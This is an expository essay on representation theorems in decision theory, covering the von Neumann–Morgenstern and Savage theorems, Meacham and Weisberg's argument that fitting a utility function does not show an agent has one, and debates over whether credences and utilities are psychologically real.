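# Representation theorems and whether agents really have utility functions

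## What a representation theorem proves

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what each option will lead to. Under its central rule, an agent weights the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. Economists, philosophers and, more recently, people who forecast the behaviour of advanced AI systems often say that an agent that chooses this way has a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes that are meant to reflect how much the agent values each. Much of the support for this way of talking comes from a family of mathematical results called representation theorems. Each proves that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, then there are numbers such that the agent always prefers the option with the highest total. This leaves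 open whether an agent whose choices fit a utility function actually has one.

A preference is a ranking of options. According to Thoma's *Decision Theory*, it is commonly understood as either a disposition to choose one option over another or a judgement that one is more worth choosing. A credence is a degree of belief, usually represented by a probability between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Thoma's example, someone is deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. If the year has a utility of 200 on a sound boat and 20 on a leaky one, its expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Staying at home has a utility of 100 either way, so living on the boat has the higher expected utility.

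The utilities 200, 20 and 100 have to come from somewhere. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of everyone's wealth is its logarithm, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. But people differ, and they value things other than money. Buchak also points out in *Decision Theory* that it is doubtful anyone can find out their exact utilities by introspection. The representation theorems offered a way around these problems by starting from preferences alone and recovering the numbers from them.

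### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. The theorem has four axioms. Most of the examples that follow come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

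Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone violates it if they cannot rank teaching two more people to read against enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty, and are not indifferent either. If preferences are dispositions to choose, Completeness holds almost automatically, because a person who must choose will choose something. But if preferences are mental comparisons, Completeness can fail, because a person may not have made the comparison.

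Transitivity requires that if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A. A traveller who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff breaks the axiom. Starting with a ticket to Amsterdam, the traveller might pay a little for each swap to a preferred destination and end up with the original ticket.

Under Continuity, whenever the agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. This applies even when one of the outcomes is death. People will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death, although many of them resist Continuity in this case because they feel that no chance of dying is worth accepting for $10.

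Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. It requires that replacing the same share of two lotteries with the same third prize leave their ranking unchanged. The economist Maurice Allais found a case in which many people's rankings do change. One ticket is drawn from a hundred. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance at $2,500 in the second. No assignment of utilities fits both, because the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires the reverse.

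The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that one can build from them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. An agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The function is unique up to positive linear transformation, which means that any other function that represents the preferences in this way equals a × u + b, for some positive number a and some number b.

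### Measuring a utility

The theorem also provides a way to measure utility. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity guarantees that the agent is indifferent between B and some gamble that gives either A or C. An experimenter varies the chance of A and finds that the agent is indifferent at 70%. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, just as the Celsius scale sets water's boiling point at 100 and its freezing point at 0. Since B is exactly as good to the agent as the gamble, u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

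From this we can derive a choice that the experimenter never observed. If the agent is offered either a 50% chance of B or a 40% chance of A, with C otherwise in both cases, the expected utilities are 0.35 and 0.40, so the agent will take the chance of A. The same answer follows from the axioms without any utilities. The agent regards B as equivalent to a 70% chance of A, so by Independence a 50% chance of B is equivalent to a 35% chance of A, and an agent who prefers A to C would rather have a 40% chance of A than a 35% chance. The utilities add no information to the preferences, but they record them compactly and let us derive many further preferences by arithmetic.

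The next table shows what happens to this prediction when the numbers change.

| | u | 4u + 1 | square root of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 3.8 | 0.84 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% chance of B, otherwise C | 0.35 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| 40% chance of A, otherwise C | 0.40 | 2.6 | 0.40 |

Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 doesn't change the choice, or any other choice among these lotteries. Some statements about utilities therefore have no content. For example, B has 70% of the utility of A on the first scale and 76% on the second, so "B is 70% as good as A" isn't a fact about the agent. As Thoma notes, the ratio between differences in utility does stay the same. On both scales, the difference between C and B is seven-thirds of the difference between B and A. Utilities also can't be compared between people. Two travellers could have identical preferences over Amsterdam,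 Bangkok and Cardiff even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

Taking square roots of the utilities preserves the order of A, B and C but reverses the prediction, so the agent now appears to favour the chance of B. That is why the theorem allows only linear rescaling. The last column assumes that one averages the utilities as they stand. Squaring each of the new utilities before averaging them would restore the right prediction.

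### Savage's theorem

Few decisions come with stated probabilities. A cook with five eggs in a bowl has to decide whether to add a sixth that may be rotten, without being told the odds. The statistician Leonard Savage studied such choices in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He distinguished states of the world, which the agent cannot control and may be unsure of, from outcomes, which are what the agent cares about. An act is a function from states to outcomes. For example, breaking the sixth egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten.

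In Savage's theorem, preferences over acts fix the probabilities as well as the utilities. Someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than if it lands tails evidently thinks heads more likely. Savage turned this observation into a definition: an agent regards one event as more probable than another if it prefers to stake a good prize on the first. Finer comparisons give numerical probabilities. If one of ten tickets will be drawn and the agent does not mind which ticket the prize is staked on, each ticket has probability 0.1 for that agent. If the agent is also indifferent between staking the prize on rain and staking it on any three of the tickets, its probability for rain is 0.3.

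Savage needed six axioms. The first combines Completeness and Transitivity. The second, the Sure Thing Principle, plays the role of Independence and requires the agent to ignore, when comparing two acts, the states in which they yield the same outcome. The next two ensure that the agent's bets reveal its beliefs. The ranking of outcomes must not change from state to state, and the size of a prize must not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. The last two are there more for the mathematics than as requirements of rationality. The agent must not be indifferent between everything, and for any strict preference between two acts, it must be possible to divide the states into events small enough that changing either act's outcome on any one of them doesn't overturn the preference.

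If there are finitely many outcomes and an agent's preferences over all acts satisfy the six axioms, then there is a probability function P over events and a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent finds act A at least as good as act B exactly when A's expected utility, computed from P and u, is at least as high as B's. P is unique, and u is unique up to positive linear transformation, as before.

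Deriving this much from a ranking requires strong assumptions. *Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) stresses Savage's condition that the desirability of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so "I drink lemonade" cannot serve as an outcome if the states include the weather. Changing the outcome to "I drink lemonade in hot weather" fixes this but creates another problem. Savage's acts include every way of pairing outcomes with states, so one of them now yields lemonade in hot weather on a cold day, and the agent must have preferences about that act too. If the value of an outcome is instead allowed to vary with the state, the same preferences fit more than one probability function.

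The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a theory that does without these nonsensical acts, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for it, but much of the uniqueness is lost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preference ordering can fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two propositions is more probable. How much one can infer from an agent's preferences therefore depends on which theorem one uses and what it assumes.

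### Three agents with the same choices

Even when all of Savage's assumptions hold, the uniqueness result is conditional on combining utilities and probabilities by taking expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes this condition explicit by defining what it is for utilities and probabilities to represent preferences "under EU-maximization". The theorems establish that only one family of utility functions fits the preferences under that rule, but not that the agent uses the rule.

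Consider three agents who choose between gambles for positive sums of money. The first values money by its logarithm, as Bernoulli supposed, and ranks gambles by the expected value of that logarithm. The second values money linearly, so that 400 is worth twice as much as 200, and ranks gambles by their geometric mean, which it finds by raising each sum to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The third looks up each choice in a table with an entry for every pair of gambles, and has no view about the value of money.

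Each agent chooses between 200 for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 100 or 400. The first agent (using logarithms to base 10) values the certain sum at 2.301 and the gamble at the average of 2 and 2.602, which is also 2.301. The second values the gamble at the square root of 100 × 400, which is 200. Both are indifferent, although the gamble pays 250 on average. If the larger prize rises to 500, both take the gamble, the first because 2.349 exceeds 2.301 and the second because 224 exceeds 200. They agree on every gamble of this kind because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. The third agent agrees with them because its table is a copy of the first agent's choices.

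An observer who applied the von Neumann–Morgenstern method to any of the three agents would get the logarithm, up to scale. This misdescribes how the second agent values money. The first agent regards the step from 100 to 200 as equal to the step from 200 to 400, while the second regards the later step as twice as large, and no choice between gambles reveals the difference. The geometric mean is one example of a general method. We can distort any utilities that fit an agent's choices with any function that preserves their order, then change the rule of combination so that it undoes the distortion before averaging, as squaring did for the square roots above. The new utilities and rule together fit the choices exactly as well as the old ones.

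The three agents make the same choices but differ in other ways. If the first agent came to care less about having 400, its attitude to every gamble with 400 as a prize would change, whereas altering one entry in the third agent's table would change only one choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that the functions Savage's theorem provides need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that some other formula may fit the agent's psychology better. They add that inference to the best explanation nonetheless seems to favour treating the expected utility representation as revealing what determines the preferences. Applied to these three agents, that inference would be right about one and wrong about the other two, even though the evidence is identical. The inference may be reasonable for people, but it is a claim about their psychology,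 and the theorem does not show how likely it is to be true.

All three agents can be represented as expected utility maximizers because their preferences have the right pattern. But if being a maximizer means forming preferences by weighting utilities by probabilities, only the first agent is one. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) use this distinction to argue that the theorems cannot serve as the foundation of decision theory.

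## Meacham and Weisberg's argument

Philosophers have wanted to use representation theorems for two purposes. The first is to say what credences and utilities are. People are surer of some things than of others, and want some things more than others, but it isn't obvious that these attitudes come in numerical amounts. If preferences fix the numbers, decision theorists don't have to rely on vague talk of confidence and desire. Meacham and Weisberg call the view that the theorems can serve this purpose characterizational representationalism. The second purpose is to justify the rules that credences ought to obey the laws of probability and that agents ought to maximize expected utility. Normative representationalism is the view that the theorems can justify these rules. Meacham and Weisberg reject both views.

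Meacham and Weisberg's argument concerns theorems like Savage's, which derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. They treat preferences as dispositions to choose, but think their criticisms apply equally if preferences are mental comparisons. They do not deny that people have beliefs and desires. In most of their examples, they assume that people do, and ask whether a theorem's numbers describe those beliefs and desires correctly.

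### Holmes and the bank machine

An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be described as an expected utility maximizer, but this doesn't show that the agent really has a utility function. A bank machine can likewise be described as a tireless human teller, even though there is no teller inside it.

In Meacham and Weisberg's other example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility, so his preferences satisfy the axioms. A blow to the head then gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes is now confident that a certain course of action would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers, and takes, the course that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem takes only preferences as its input, so it still assigns Holmes the probabilities and utilities he had before the blow, which are no longer his.

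One might object that nobody could be in this state, because a desire that never moved Holmes to act would not be a desire. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this may be true, but it is a further claim about how belief, desire and preference are connected, not part of the theorem. Characterizational representationalism needs a claim of this kind, either as an empirical hypothesis about minds or as a definition. They argue that the hypotheses lack support and that the definitions are no longer about belief and desire in the ordinary sense.

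### If the link is an empirical hypothesis

On the actual representation view, people's preferences satisfy the axioms, and the numbers that the theorem assigns are their credences and utilities. Everyday experience counts against this. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still be so afraid of them that she leaves the room rather than brush one off a desk, so her preference is a poor guide to what she believes. A dieter who gives in to a craving seems to act against what he thinks best.

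A defender can say that the dieter's craving briefly raised the utility of eating the treat, but the same reply would reconcile any behaviour with maximization. Utility would then be whatever in preference is not explained by belief, and would no longer match the notion of desire we use to explain or criticize the dieter's lapse. Jeffrey suggested instead that the dieter prefers the treat but would rather not have that preference. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the dieter would then still be maximizing expected utility, so nobody could fault him for eating it.

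They also cite experiments. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version of Allais's problem with hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds.

| | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| Second choice | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |
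| | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |

No assignment of utilities fits both majority choices, as the calculation for Allais's hundred tickets showed. Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain such results. According to this theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and give small probabilities more weight than expected utility theory allows.

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 1979 paper's 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The contrast between the two choices in the table appeared in every country, but most effects were smaller than in 1979. About 44% of the paired answers were consistent with expected utility theory, and 91% were consistent with prospect theory. This comparison favours prospect theory, because any pair of answers that fits expected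 utility also fits some version of prospect theory. The share that fitted prospect theory alone, 47%, is more informative.

The effect also depends on how experimenters set up the choice. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and concluded that the finding is fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, as in Kahneman and Tversky's questions, and under some conditions it reverses. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, found that the other best-known violation of the theory also depends on experimental design. In this violation, people who prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 often switch when both probabilities are divided by four. These reviews make it harder to say how common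 violations are outside the laboratory. The results still count against the actual representation view, because a reversed Allais pattern also breaks Independence, and a fixed set of utilities should not change when someone describes the same gamble differently.

There is also evidence against Transitivity. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet.

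A weaker hypothesis, the approximate representation view, is that people come close to satisfying the axioms, and that their credences and utilities are close to those the theorem assigns to some similar set of preferences that does satisfy them. Meacham and Weisberg object that this is interesting only if no theory at the same level of abstraction does better, and that several do, including later versions of prospect theory. This standard is demanding, since Newtonian mechanics is still a valuable approximation even though relativity is more accurate. Expected utility theory is also simpler than its rivals, which typically add a function for how people weight probabilities.

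Their other objection to the approximate view is stronger, because it doesn't depend on which model predicts best. Philosophers turned to the theorems to say precisely what credences and utilities are, and an approximation doesn't do that. The approximate view preserves only the rough truth that people will generally stake more on what they are surer of, which everyone already knew. The experiments contradict the more exact claim that what people will stake rises in proportion to their credence.

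The counterfactual representation view is even more cautious: if someone's preferences did satisfy the axioms, the theorem's numbers would be that person's credences and utilities. Experiments on ordinary people can neither refute nor support this, and people with very different psychologies could satisfy the axioms. They might have probabilistic credences but combine them with utilities by a rule other than maximizing expected utility, or form their preferences without numerical credences or utilities. They might also value the same outcome differently in different states of the world, which Savage's theorem doesn't allow.

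Meacham and Weisberg compare the counterfactual view to the claim that if humans were perfect utilitarians, they would have no bodily desires. Losing those desires is one way to become perfectly impartial, but an iron will or friendship with every sentient creature might also work, and psychology gives us no basis for saying which would occur. Even if the counterfactual view were true, it would not tell us what credences and utilities actual people have, since their preferences violate the axioms.

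### If the link is a definition

Decision theorists could avoid all this evidence by defining an agent's credences and utilities as whatever numbers the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg call this the stipulative view. Such a definition is permissible, but it gives no reason to think that the numbers have anything to do with what people believe and want. The theorem also assigns no numbers to people who violate the axioms, so on this definition most people have neither credences nor utilities.

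The explicative view adds that the new terms are improved replacements for the old ones. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a good replacement for a vague concept is simple, precise and fruitful, and applies to mostly the same cases as the original. The defined credences and utilities are simple and precise. But they don't apply to most of the people we ordinarily describe as believing and wanting things, so they can't replace the ordinary concepts for describing those people, predicting what they will do or advising them.

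Defining the terms this way also makes it impossible to break the rule that agents ought to maximize expected utility. Agents with utilities in the defined sense maximize expected utility automatically, and the rule doesn't apply to anyone else. One could reinterpret the rule as an instruction to acquire credences and utilities of this kind, but it would then give no guidance about any particular decision, because every option is best under some probabilities and utilities.

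### From the axioms to the rule

The standard argument for normative representationalism has two premises:

1. An agent's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms.
2. If they do, the theorem shows that the agent can be represented as having probabilistic credences and maximizing expected utility.

The argument from representation theorems concludes that agents ought to have probabilistic credences and maximize expected utility. Even if both premises are true, it follows only that agents ought to be *representable* as doing so. Meacham and Weisberg imagine a man, Jones, whose own credences and utilities favour drinking the glass of old whisky in front of him, but who prefers to pour it down the sink. If his preferences as a whole match those of a puritan who maximizes expected utility, Jones satisfies every axiom while acting against his own beliefs and desires.

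To close the gap, the argument needs another premise, which Meacham and Weisberg, following the philosopher David Christensen, call Representation Accuracy. It says that if a unique pair of probability and utility functions represents an agent's preferences by expected utility maximization, those functions are the agent's actual credences and utilities. The premise applies only to agents who satisfy the axioms, so evidence that people violate them doesn't refute it. But if it is meant as a hypothesis about minds, it has the same weakness as the counterfactual view, since nobody has evidence about the psychology of such agents. If it is meant as a definition, it makes the rule impossible to break.

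A defender could settle for the conclusion that agents ought to act *as if* they were maximizing expected utility. But acting this way just means having preferences that satisfy the axioms, which the first premise already required. The theorem is still useful because it shows that an agent can meet a long list of requirements by doing one kind of calculation, but it adds no reason to meet them.

Christensen tries to replace Representation Accuracy with a norm he calls Informed Preference. It says that an agent who has a higher credence in B than in A ought to prefer a bet that wins a prize if B happens over a bet that wins the same prize if A happens. Savage treated this connection as a definition. Because Christensen treats it as a norm, he can accept that someone could be in Holmes's condition while insisting that being in that condition would be irrational. He then argues that an agent's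 preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, that its credences ought to fit those preferences, and that only one probability function fits them, so the agent's credences ought to be probabilities.

Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem rules out only other *probability* functions. Many credence assignments that are not probabilities fit the same preferences. Their example converts each probability p into f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2, and assigns infinity when p is 1. The next table applies this conversion to two tosses of a fair coin.

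| Event | p | f(p) |
|---|---|---|
| The first toss lands both heads and tails | 0 | −1 |
| Tails, then heads | 0.25 | −0.67 |
| The first toss lands heads | 0.5 | 0 |
| At least one toss lands heads | 0.75 | 2 |
| Each toss lands heads or tails | 1 | infinity |

Both columns rank the events in the same order, so they lead to the same bets and satisfy Informed Preference equally well. But the numbers in the last column are not probabilities. Some are negative, and the certain event gets infinity instead of 1. They also don't add the way probabilities do. There are two ways to get at least one head, which are heads on the first toss or tails and then heads. These exclude each other, so their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 add up to the probability of at least one head, 0.75. Their values of f add up to −0.67, but the value of f for at least one head is 2.

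An agent with these strange credences could even make all the choices of an expected utility maximizer, by weighting each utility by 1 − 1/(f + 2) instead of by f. For f = 2 this gives 0.75, the original probability. The philosopher Lyle Zynda denies that p and f(p) describe different states of mind, but that is a claim about what credences are, and it does not follow from the theorem.

Informed Preference does support the weaker conclusion that credences ought to have the same *order* as some set of probabilities. For instance, if A seems likelier than B, and C excludes both, then "A or C" should seem likelier than "B or C". Meacham and Weisberg accept that this argument is valid but doubt that it would persuade anyone. Its premises include all of Savage's axioms, some of them awkward and technical, and these are less plausible than the conclusion.

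### Expected utility as the best explanation

The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that expected utility is probably the best explanation of preferences that satisfy the axioms, has some force. Suppose someone ranks thousands of gambles without breaking an axiom. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if the person had formed each preference separately, but stable credences and utilities combined by taking expectations would produce it automatically. Even Holmes and the agent with the look-up table give the reply some support. Holmes's preferences are orderly because he maximized expected utility before the blow, and the other agent's are orderly because the table copies a maximizer's choices. In both cases expected utility explains where the pattern came from, although it misdescribes the agent's present state.

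But the agent who ranked gambles by their geometric mean had equally orderly preferences, and no maximizer in its history. An investor might also check her preferences against the axioms and revise whichever one causes a violation. The utilities that fit her final ranking would then result from the revisions, not cause them. Choosing between these explanations would require evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as how the agent reasons, or whether a change in its confidence about one event alters every bet on that event at once.

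The reply also gives the theorem a smaller role than normative representationalism requires. Representation Accuracy would now rest on a psychological hypothesis, which has to be weighed against others. It is a weak hypothesis about people, because they lack the perfectly orderly preferences it is supposed to explain. It might well be the best hypothesis about an agent that had such preferences, but establishing that would require evidence about the agent.

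Meacham and Weisberg recommend something close to this. They would treat credences and utilities as theoretical notions derived from everyday ones like confidence and desire, and leave psychologists to find out how these theoretical notions behave and whether they are viable. Philosophers would have to defend the rule of maximizing expected utility as they defend moral principles, by weighing its advantages and disadvantages and comparing its verdicts with considered judgements about cases.

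### Decision theory without the theorems

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, defends the rule more systematically. He recommends treating credences and utilities as psychological features that don't depend on an agent's preferences, and then asking which preferences they require. He supports the claim that credences ought to be probabilities with an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that doesn't involve choice. Joyce proved that, on certain assumptions about how to measure closeness to the truth, for any credences that break the laws of probability there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth however the world turns out.

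Easwaran's basic rule for preferences is dominance, which requires an agent to prefer one act to another if the first has a better outcome in every state. This leaves most pairs of acts unranked. For example, suppose one act yields 3 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while another yields 1 unit either way. The first is better on heads and worse on tails, so dominance does not rank them.

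He therefore adds two rules of indifference. Under the first, the agent should not care which states produce which outcomes as long as the probabilities match, so a prize on heads is as good as the same prize on an odd roll of a fair die. Under the second, the trade-off rule, the agent should be indifferent between two acts if one is better by some amount in certain states and worse by the same amount in equally probable states. Moving 1.5 units from heads to tails turns the coin toss into 1.5 units either way, which is as good as the original toss by the trade-off rule. Since 1.5 units is better than 1 in both states, the agent should prefer the toss.

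Easwaran proves that under standard assumptions these rules never conflict, and that if utilities have upper and lower bounds, they yield every strict preference that expected utility theory does. They also settle some cases that the theory can't. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ units of utility if this takes n tosses, so the game's expected utility is infinite. Adding a separate toss that gains 3 units on heads and loses 1 on tails leaves the expected utility infinite, so expected utility theory cannot rank the two games. By the trade-off rule, the extra toss is as good as one that gains 1.5 units on heads and 0.5 on tails, so the agent should prefer the game that includes it.

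This approach avoids the gap in the standard argument because it never infers an agent's state of mind from its preferences. Jones would be violating a norm, since his credences and utilities require him to drink the whisky. But the trade-off rule plays much the same role as Independence in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and people who defend the common choices in Allais's problem will reject it too. Easwaran acknowledges that the rule conflicts with theories that permit this sensitivity to risk, and suggests that a modified rule could accommodate them.

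The rule also presupposes that one difference in utility can equal another. Easwaran leaves open what in an agent's psychology would make this true, and allows that the answer may lead back to a representation theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare such differences using choices between gambles, but Easwaran can't do this, because those choices are what he is trying to justify.

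## Are utilities real or constructed from preferences?

Easwaran's approach assumes that people have utilities before they have preferences, but many economists and some philosophers think preferences come first. Constructivism is the view that preferences are basic, and that credences and utilities are only a way of representing them. Realism is the view that credences and utilities are psychological states that help to cause preferences. Both sides can agree that Ann prefers coffee to tea exactly when coffee has the higher utility for her, but a constructivist thinks it has the higher utility because she prefers it, while a realist thinks she prefers it because she values it more.

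Whether utilities are real is a separate question from what preferences are. Behaviourists take a preference to be a disposition to choose, while mentalists take it to be a mental comparison. A constructivist can accept that Ann really compares the two drinks in her mind and still hold that the numbers only represent her preferences. A realist can hold that preferences are dispositions to choose, and that credences and utilities are the mental states behind them. Meacham and Weisberg describe Holmes this way.

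The two distinctions are easy to confuse because writers also apply the labels "mentalistic" and "behaviouristic" to utilities. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) calls an interpretation mentalistic if it regards credences and utilities as psychologically real, which is realism, and behaviouristic if it regards them as mere representations of preferences, which is constructivism.

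### Mental states as unobservables

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend what they call "mindless economics", the view that choices are the only evidence for an economic theory and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) reply that this view confuses a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Physicists infer electrons from trails in a cloud chamber, and few doubt that electrons exist.

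Their positive argument starts from the premise that in any normal science, people provisionally accept the unobservable things their best theories cannot do without. The best theories of economic choice all contain something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs. So if economics is a normal science, economists should accept that these mental states exist, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.

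The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a polite dinner guest who takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when offered only the medium and small ones. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, but several explanations do, such as that the guest is following a rule of politeness or wants the host's approval. These explanations predict different answers if someone asks the guest about the choice, and they may predict different behaviour when nobody is watching. Dietrich and List conclude that there can be a fact about which explanation is correct even if the choices seen so far do not settle it.

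The argument supports the reality of only those mental states that appear in the best theory. If prospect theory describes people better than expected utility theory does, the argument supports the reality of prospect theory's values and decision weights, not of the utilities that Savage's theorem assigns. It also doesn't show that every feature of the numbers is real, since the ratios between utilities are not.

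Okasha argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing how people choose, but that we still need the behaviouristic one when the aim is normative. Meacham and Weisberg's argument suggests a possible reason for this difference. A desire can explain a choice only if the two are distinct. But if utilities merely represent preferences, the normative argument no longer needs Representation Accuracy as a premise about minds, although its advice then amounts to no more than the axioms.

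### Explaining everyday choices

Mentalists often say that only their reading lets decision theory explain behaviour as we ordinarily do, by citing what people want and believe. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the behaviourist reading is better even for this purpose.

In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. A decision-theoretic model cannot use just "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea" as the outcomes, because she would then strictly prefer each to the other. It needs more detailed outcomes, such as drinking coffee before an important meeting. To cover other mornings, it would also have to specify how good the coffee is, whether she is in a hurry and whether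 the milk is running low.

The flatmate's explanation cites simple attitudes, like enjoying the taste of coffee. A preference between two detailed outcomes doesn't show which detail mattered, and Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes to such outcomes at all. Someone with good habits may choose consistently, and for a reason, without ever comparing the outcomes as wholes. The theory applies to this person if preferences are dispositions to choose, but not if they are mental comparisons. If they are dispositions, it also applies to the rats and pigeons whose choices economists have studied. Either way, we can use the pattern of choices to work out which simple attitudes lie behind it.

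Thoma extends the argument to utilities, since a model attaches them to the same detailed outcomes. She has other reasons for rejecting realism about utility, but this argument shows only that the utilities in a typical model may not measure desires. Desires could still be real and come in degrees. The argument also relies on parsimony. Weighing the taste of coffee against the need to stay calm might lead straight to a choice, so she sees no reason to think that it first produces an overall evaluation. Direct evidence of such an evaluation, from brain recordings for example, would weaken her case.

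### Attitudes as the best interpretation

The philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson held that an agent has whatever attitudes best make sense of that agent. They imagined a "radical interpreter" who knows all the physical facts about a person and must work out what that person believes, wants and means. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, explain how representation theorems seem to make this possible. The interpreter observes the behaviour of a woman called Karla and assigns her preferences that satisfy the axioms of Jeffrey's theory. Bolker's theorem then yields credences and utilities that represent those preferences. If having certain credences and utilities is nothing more than having preferences that they represent, the interpreter's attributions cannot be wrong.

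This position, interpretationism, would remove the distinction between representing Karla as a maximizer and her being one. It wouldn't make her attitudes fictions, because Lewis regarded credences and utilities as psychologically real. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter who relies on existing theorems faces a trilemma: the method fails to single out the correct interpretation, doesn't apply to ordinary people, or requires information the interpreter cannot have.

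Each problem in the trilemma has a plausible source. Bolker's theorem allows several probability functions to fit the same preferences. Ordinary people violate the axioms. A preference for tea over coffee is already a mental state about something, so an interpreter who starts with only physical facts cannot take Karla's preferences as given. Davidson rejected the philosopher Frank Ramsey's earlier method for a similar reason. It involves offering people bets, and the interpreter would first have to know what the words of the bet mean to them. The trilemma does not rule out interpretationism based on other principles, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson see little prospect of a new decision theory that would avoid the trilemma.

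### Zynda's example

Even if realists are right that people have credences and utilities, they still have to say which features of the numbers describe something in the mind. In the next table, Ann can either take a gift, which she gets in any weather, or accept a bet, in which she wins a prize if tomorrow is dry and owes a forfeit if it rains.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.2 | 0.8 |
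| 9p + 1 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Utility of the bet | −10 | 10 |
| Utility of the gift | 5 | 5 |

The bet has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = 6, and the gift has 5, so Ann bets. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that we could describe her differently. We replace each probability p with 9p + 1, so that an impossible event gets 1 and a certain event gets 10. If Ann multiplied utilities by these credences and added the results, she would get 54 for the bet and 55 for the gift, and would take the gift. So we also have to change the rule. Ann now multiplies each utility by the new credence, subtracts the utility once, and then adds the results. Since (9p + 1) × u − u = 9 × p × u, every total is nine times the expected utility. The bet scores 54 and the gift 45, so Ann still bets, and her choices in every other case also stay the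 same.

Zynda responded that, if both descriptions are correct, at most the features they share are real. He applied this principle to every credence function that can be combined with values in some way to yield the same preferences. These functions needn't add up as probabilities do, but he argued that they all rank events in the same order. It would then be a real fact about Ann that she thinks dry weather likelier than rain, but not that she thinks it four times as likely.

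Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much. If only the order is real, it makes no sense to say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, but we need such claims to explain how people deliberate. Anyone would immediately stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but would take longer to choose between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. The smaller difference in credence helps to explain the longer time. It also makes no sense, if only the order is real, to say that one person is more confident of a claim than another person is, but we need such comparisons to explain why one accepts the claim and the other doubts it.

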